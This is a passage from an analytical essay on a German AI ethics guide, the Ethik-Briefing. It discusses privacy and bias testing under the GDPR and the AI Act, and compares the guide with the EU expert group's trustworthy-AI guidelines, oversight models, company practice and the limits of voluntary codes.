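- **Anonymised or pseudonymised data.** Anonymised data no longer identify anyone. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the name, and whoever holds the key can reverse this.
- **Differential privacy.** This technique adds carefully measured random noise, so that the results reveal almost nothing about whether a particular person's data were included.
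- **Consent and withdrawal.** Providers and users should ask for consent to collect and process data, mention the AI system when they do so, and offer an easy way to withdraw consent later.
- **Privacy by design.** Developers should build privacy into the technology, since legal rules cannot secure it alone. This includes high security standards and limits on passing data from one context to another.

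When a person withdraws consent, a company can delete their record, but a model that has already learned from the record keeps what it learned, and removing that may require retraining. The guide does not discuss this problem, but it does acknowledge that learning systems often need huge amounts of data, which makes it difficult to collect as little as possible.

### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

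A company that tests its software for ethnic bias needs to know people's ethnicity. The GDPR gives this information special protection, along with data on health, religion and some other matters, and forbids companies to process it unless an exception applies. Sex is not one of these special categories, so privacy law is less of an obstacle to testing for bias against women.

Anonymisation solves only part of the problem. Developers can remove applicants' names and keep their ethnicity, but if only two people from a small minority applied, a colleague may still recognise them. Developers can also ask for explicit consent, but applicants may feel unable to refuse, and those who agree may not be typical of the rest. The guide merely accepts that one value sometimes has to give way to another.

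Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has specifically addressed this conflict. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' overview *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special categories of data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers must limit the reuse of the data, protect them with up-to-date security measures, and delete them after correcting the bias.

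The permission extends to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process the data only if this is strictly necessary to detect biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Commission had proposed requiring only "necessity", but the Council and the Parliament insisted on strict necessity. Article 4a does not oblige anyone to test for bias.

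EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amending law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. This concern seems most convincing for everyday products, where a company could collect data on ethnicity to correct a fairly minor bias. The case for the permission is much stronger for recruitment software, because without such data it is very hard to show that a system puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. Even with the permission, an employer who has never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has to ask them or find another source for the data.

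### Should affected people withhold their data?

The guide advises affected people to avoid, whenever possible, providing data that could lead to discrimination or using AI systems that discriminate. acatech's press release likewise holds people themselves responsible for handling their data carefully.

The advice to withhold personal details gives weak protection. An applicant rarely knows which systems discriminate or which facts count against her. If she leaves out her sex, her career break may still reveal it, and the software may mark her down for the gap if she leaves out the break. The advice also makes bias harder to detect, because when members of a minority conceal their ethnicity, developers have less data to check whether the software treats that minority worse.

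It is also hard to reconcile with the guide's ban on shifting one's duties onto others. One can defend it as ordinary prudence, like locking the front door. A burglar is no less guilty if the owner forgets, and the guide likewise does not excuse developers when people reveal too much. But the guide would be more consistent if it added that nobody loses a claim by giving an honest answer.

The Ethik-Briefing acknowledges part of the problem. It says that people who give up a technology suffer disadvantages, so a variety of products must guarantee a free choice. This works reasonably well for voice assistants, which people can compare in a shop or do without, but not for recruitment or welfare software, which the employer or the authority chooses.

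The Ethik-Briefing makes a better suggestion to policymakers, which is to regulate particular uses of AI directly instead of leaving providers to settle them in privacy notices and terms of service. The ban on social scoring is a rule of this kind, because it applies even if people agree to the scoring. The AI Act's high-risk duties for recruitment software begin only in December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law.

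## How the guide compares with the EU expert group's guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group published a first draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text in April 2019, eighteen months before the Ethik-Briefing appeared.

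The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, where robustness covers a system's social environment as well as its technology. The expert group derived four principles from the fundamental rights in EU law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that companies should be open about what a system is for and able to explain its decisions. The principles lead to seven requirements for AI systems, and an assessment list gives questions for each requirement that a company can ask about its own system.

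The guide has a similar structure to the EU group's guidelines, with values leading to principles, prerequisites and options. The two differ in form mainly at the most practical level, where the EU guidelines contain questions and the guide contains recommendations for particular groups of people.

### What the guide took from the EU text

Heesen and her co-authors used the EU text for orientation and cite it eight times when setting out their criteria:

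- **Self-determination.** People can decide for themselves only if they know that they are dealing with an AI system and how it works. Developers should appoint an ombudsperson to check that they monitor development properly, and should raise awareness of ethical problems among their staff.
- **Justice.** Everyone should have fair access to the benefits of AI. Affected people need a way to report discrimination, and developers should build in a procedure for safely aborting a process. Providers and users should have ways to detect harm and react to it, and users should guard against trusting a system too much.
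- **Privacy.** Data protection also covers the data that a system generates while someone is using it.

Most of these borrowings are practical measures. Four of them (the complaints channel, the safe abort, the detection of harm and the warning against too much trust) closely match questions in the 2019 assessment list. One question is whether the company has a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. The guide turns this into a recommendation and usefully assigns it to developers, since a bank that buys its credit-scoring software can hardly install a stop button itself.

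The guide gives the ombudsperson more power than most of its other safeguards. This person or office should check the developer's conduct neutrally and impose sanctions if necessary. But the developer appoints the ombudsperson, and the guide does not explain how someone on a company's payroll could sanction that company.

Some of the influence was less direct. The guide demands that everyone involved be able to follow why a system reaches a result, citing a 2018 framework by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others. Floridi also belonged to the EU expert group, which took its principle of explicability from the same framework.

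Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2020) also lists four people from the EU expert group among the platform's members: Wilhelm Bauer, Christoph Peylo, Sami Haddadin and Philipp Slusallek. Bauer and Peylo each co-led one of the platform's working groups, and the OECD's *Wilhelm Bauer* profile mentions both of Bauer's roles. None of the four sat in the working group that produced the guide, and its authors could read the published guidelines anyway, so this overlap probably explains little about the guide's content.

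### The seven requirements in the guide

All seven EU requirements have some counterpart in the guide, though not always in the same place or with the same weight.

| EU requirement | What it covers | Counterpart in the guide | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human agency and oversight** | Informed decisions by people; suitable forms of oversight | Self-determination; final human decision | The EU text also accepts looser forms of oversight |
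| **Technical robustness and safety** | Security, accuracy, reliability, reproducible results, a fallback plan | Basic assumption of robustness; safe abort; security standards | The guide has no separate demand for accuracy or reproducibility |
| **Privacy and data governance** | Data protection; quality and integrity of data; legitimate access | Privacy and personality; quality of training data | The guide adds anonymity in public and protection from false portrayals |
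| **Transparency** | Traceability; explanations suited to the person; notice that AI is in use; openness about a system's limits | Explainability and comprehensibility | The guide adds a public register of AI products |
| **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness** | Avoiding unfair bias; access regardless of disability; involving stakeholders | Justice, with its principles of equality, diversity and fair access | The guide does not mention disability |
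| **Societal and environmental well-being** | Benefits for all, including future generations; care for the environment and other living beings | Common good; avoiding harm; sustainability | The guide puts the common good above everything else but has no specific measures for the environment |
| **Accountability** | Responsibility, audits, accessible redress | Attribution of responsibility; records; certification; compensation | The guide adds insurance and possible changes to civil and criminal law |

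The effect of these choices is clearest for robustness. The EU guidelines treat it as a requirement with several parts, so a company has to consider accuracy and a fallback plan separately. The guide treats it as a basic assumption and covers it in one sentence. A developer who used only the guide would find much more advice on telling customers about AI than on measuring how often it is wrong, although error rates matter at least as much to a loan applicant.

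The guide goes further than the EU guidelines on markets. It lists a varied supply of products and open interfaces as prerequisites of self-determination, while neither is among the seven EU requirements. The guide also includes options for policymakers under every value, whereas the EU expert group put its advice to governments in a separate paper on policy and investment in June 2019.

### Oversight, balancing and the law

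The most important disagreement is about human control. The guide asks developers to leave the final decision to a person, with two narrow exceptions. The EU expert group distinguishes three forms of oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop.** A person can intervene in every decision. A bank employee would look at each loan application before the bank accepted or refused it.
- **Human-on-the-loop.** People can intervene while designing the system and monitor it in operation. The software would decide on loans, and the employee would watch the results and step in if something looked wrong.
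- **Human-in-command.** People oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. The bank's managers could decide not to use the software at all, or only for small loans.

The EU text says that the ability to intervene in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A spam filter is an example. Read literally, the guide would require someone to confirm what happens to every message, which would defeat the filter's purpose. The guide's first exception does not cover the filter, because it sometimes hides a message the recipient wanted, so its decisions are not guaranteed to be to the recipient's advantage. The second exception does not apply either, because the filter affects people.

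The EU approach seems better for such cases. It also requires more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight. But it leaves the choice of oversight largely to the company, and a bank could choose to monitor the system rather than have staff decide each case because monitoring is cheaper. For loans, jobs and welfare benefits, the guide's default gives the affected person a clearer claim to a human decision, though this does little for them if the employee merely signs off on the software's result.

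The two texts also handle conflicts between requirements differently. The EU expert group calls its seven requirements equally important but accepts that they can conflict in particular cases. Companies should then acknowledge the conflict, weigh the risks to fundamental rights, and document their decision. If they find no ethically acceptable compromise, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. Some rights, such as human dignity, may never be balanced against other goals, so a care home could not justify degrading surveillance of its residents on safety grounds.

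In the guide, too, one value may have to give way to another, but the guide has no such procedure and no explicit exemption. However, its definition of equality includes the principle that human dignity cannot be restricted, so its position on dignity is probably the same as the EU expert group's. Stating this in the rule on conflicts would have been clearer, because readers have to connect two passages eight pages apart.

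Neither the guide nor the EU guidelines tell a company in detail what the law requires. The EU guidelines name lawfulness as one of the three components of trustworthy AI but explicitly leave it aside and deal with the other two. The guide treats compliance with the law as a basic assumption. It makes more use of legal provisions than the EU guidelines do, referring to particular articles of the GDPR and suggesting where politicians might change the rules.

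### From principles to a checklist

The EU expert group tested its assessment list after publishing it. From June to December 2019, companies and other organisations could try the questions, fill in a survey and upload suggestions, and some gave in-depth interviews. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020 as a document and as a prototype web tool.

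Companies can use the list to find risks in AI systems that they develop, use or buy. The list is voluntary, and they may add or leave out questions to suit their industry. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self-Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that there was no self-certification scheme that would let companies show others they had followed the list.

The guide cites the April 2019 guidelines but not the revised list. Its authors last accessed the EU text on 26 June 2020, three weeks before the revised list came out, although they consulted some other sources as late as September. The omission matters because the guide has no questions or scores of its own. A company that read the guide in October 2020 and wanted to check a product would have benefited from a reference to the EU tool.

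Heesen had already co-authored a report on another way of measuring such things, published in April 2020 by VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. The report's model breaks each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which are checkable facts. The guide does not cite this report either.

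One of the values is transparency, and one of its criteria is that a company discloses where its data come from. An indicator for this is whether the company has documented the origin of the data. The observables are graded answers:

1. The company logs all training and operating data and keeps track of different versions.
2. An intermediary, such as the data supplier, does this.
3. Nobody logs the data.

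The answers contribute to a rating for each value, and the report proposed showing these ratings on a label like the EU's energy label for fridges. VDE developed the model into a technical specification in 2022.

The guide also recommends that developers disclose where their raw data come from, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the second answer is good enough. With the model, a buyer can see the difference and demand a minimum grade. But a company that has carefully documented ten years of biased hiring decisions would get the top grade on this indicator. The bias would have to show up in the rating for justice, and bias is much harder to reduce to a few observable facts.

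### What the three companies said

The guide offers examples from practice instead of a checklist. They come from its interviews with representatives of SAP, Deutsche Telekom and datanizing, which all develop AI and use it in their products. The three companies see ethics as a possible selling point and do not share the common fear that it puts a company at a disadvantage against less scrupulous competitors.

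SAP, a large software company, has an internal handbook on AI ethics for employees who develop AI or work with it. It contains seven values, including acting without prejudice, transparency and integrity. The handbook covers a product from initial strategy through the choice and storage of data to compliance checks in sales, and addresses the different professions involved. SAP developed its AI guidelines through an internal steering group and an external advisory board, which it had set up at the end of 2018.

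Deutsche Telekom adopted binding guidelines for itself in spring 2018. They require that someone be clearly responsible for each AI system, and that customers be able to see when they are dealing with one and which of their data it processes. The company added the guidelines as a step in the privacy and security assessment that is standard for all projects that develop or introduce new technology.

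The start-up datanizing uses the image of a Swiss army knife to explain its text analysis to customers, and it also wrote an introduction to AI for people from other fields. Its founder, Stephanie Fischer, argues that AI should be open to career changers because a few specialists cannot recognise the needs of a whole population.

Telekom's assessment seems the most useful model for other companies because projects have to pass it, whereas engineers can forget a handbook. The guide does not report whether the assessment has ever stopped or changed an AI product, which would be the best evidence that it works.

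The guide's other example is the coronavirus app that Telekom and SAP built in 2020. According to the guide, an earlier project team had made mistakes in its haste, which led to a lack of transparency and privacy concerns. The two companies then took over and deliberately worked openly. This is a good argument for transparency in software, but it has little to do with AI, since the app traced contacts by exchanging Bluetooth signals between phones.

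The interviews are also weak evidence that the guide can be put into practice. All three companies belonged to the platform, and Thomas Schauf, who spoke for Telekom, sat in the same working group as the authors. SAP and Telekom had begun their own programmes before the guide existed. Their examples show that well-resourced companies can write ethical rules and fit them into existing procedures, but not whether a medium-sized manufacturer could do so with the help of a 31-page white paper. The authors also did not interview an organisation that only uses AI, such as a welfare office, although users are one of the guide's main audiences.

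### Can voluntary guidelines work?

The most serious objection to both the German guide and the EU guidelines is that nothing happens to a company that ignores them. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of AI guidelines and found that they generally lack any means of enforcement. He also argued that companies can use such commitments for marketing and to discourage binding laws. The German guide cites his paper, but only on diversity.

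Hagendorff cited an experiment in which researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work. Some participants had first seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, but this made no significant difference to their answers. The experiment suggests that a company will achieve little if it only sends the Ethik-Briefing to its staff. It does not count against a compulsory step like Telekom's, because it tested only the effect of seeing a code.

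The digital rights organisation Access Now had a member in the EU expert group, Fanny Hidvegi, yet considered the group's guidelines insufficient. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now supported the aims of the guidelines but called them only a first step, and insisted that the EU had a duty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Heesen and her co-authors similarly concede, before presenting the company examples, that despite such efforts one must still ask in each case whether the state needs to regulate. They conclude that some uses of AI require uniform standards set by politicians, and elsewhere they recommend compulsory certification of data protection for risky applications. Hagendorff's suspicion that ethics serves to keep the law away therefore does not fit the guide very well. But the guide does not identify which uses need binding standards, so a company could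 assume that its own product is not among them.

The platform pursued certification, in which an outside body checks a system against fixed criteria and confirms the result, as a more reliable alternative. The working group behind the Ethik-Briefing and the platform's group on technology and data science published a first paper on certification in April 2020, and a longer white paper followed in November. According to a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the platform's steering committee took up the EU's three components that same month, regarding AI as trustworthy only if it was lawful, ethical and robust, and wanted to base certification on these conditions. The committee also warned against over-regulation, so that certification would not hold back innovation.

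Certification would answer part of Hagendorff's objection, because customers could see which companies had passed. Unless the law required it, though, it would have little effect on a company whose customers did not care. Job applicants and people claiming benefits usually cannot choose a certified system themselves, because they are not the customers.

The AI Act has since listed the seven requirements of the EU guidelines in its introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties. The recitals present them as non-binding principles that developers should apply where possible and that should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes for systems that are not high-risk and mentions the EU's ethical guidelines as a possible source. For high-risk systems, the Act has binding rules on several of the same subjects, including human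 oversight, robustness, data quality and transparency. The maker of a music recommender can therefore still treat most of the seven requirements as voluntary, but makers of recruitment software will have to meet legal versions of several of them from December 2027.
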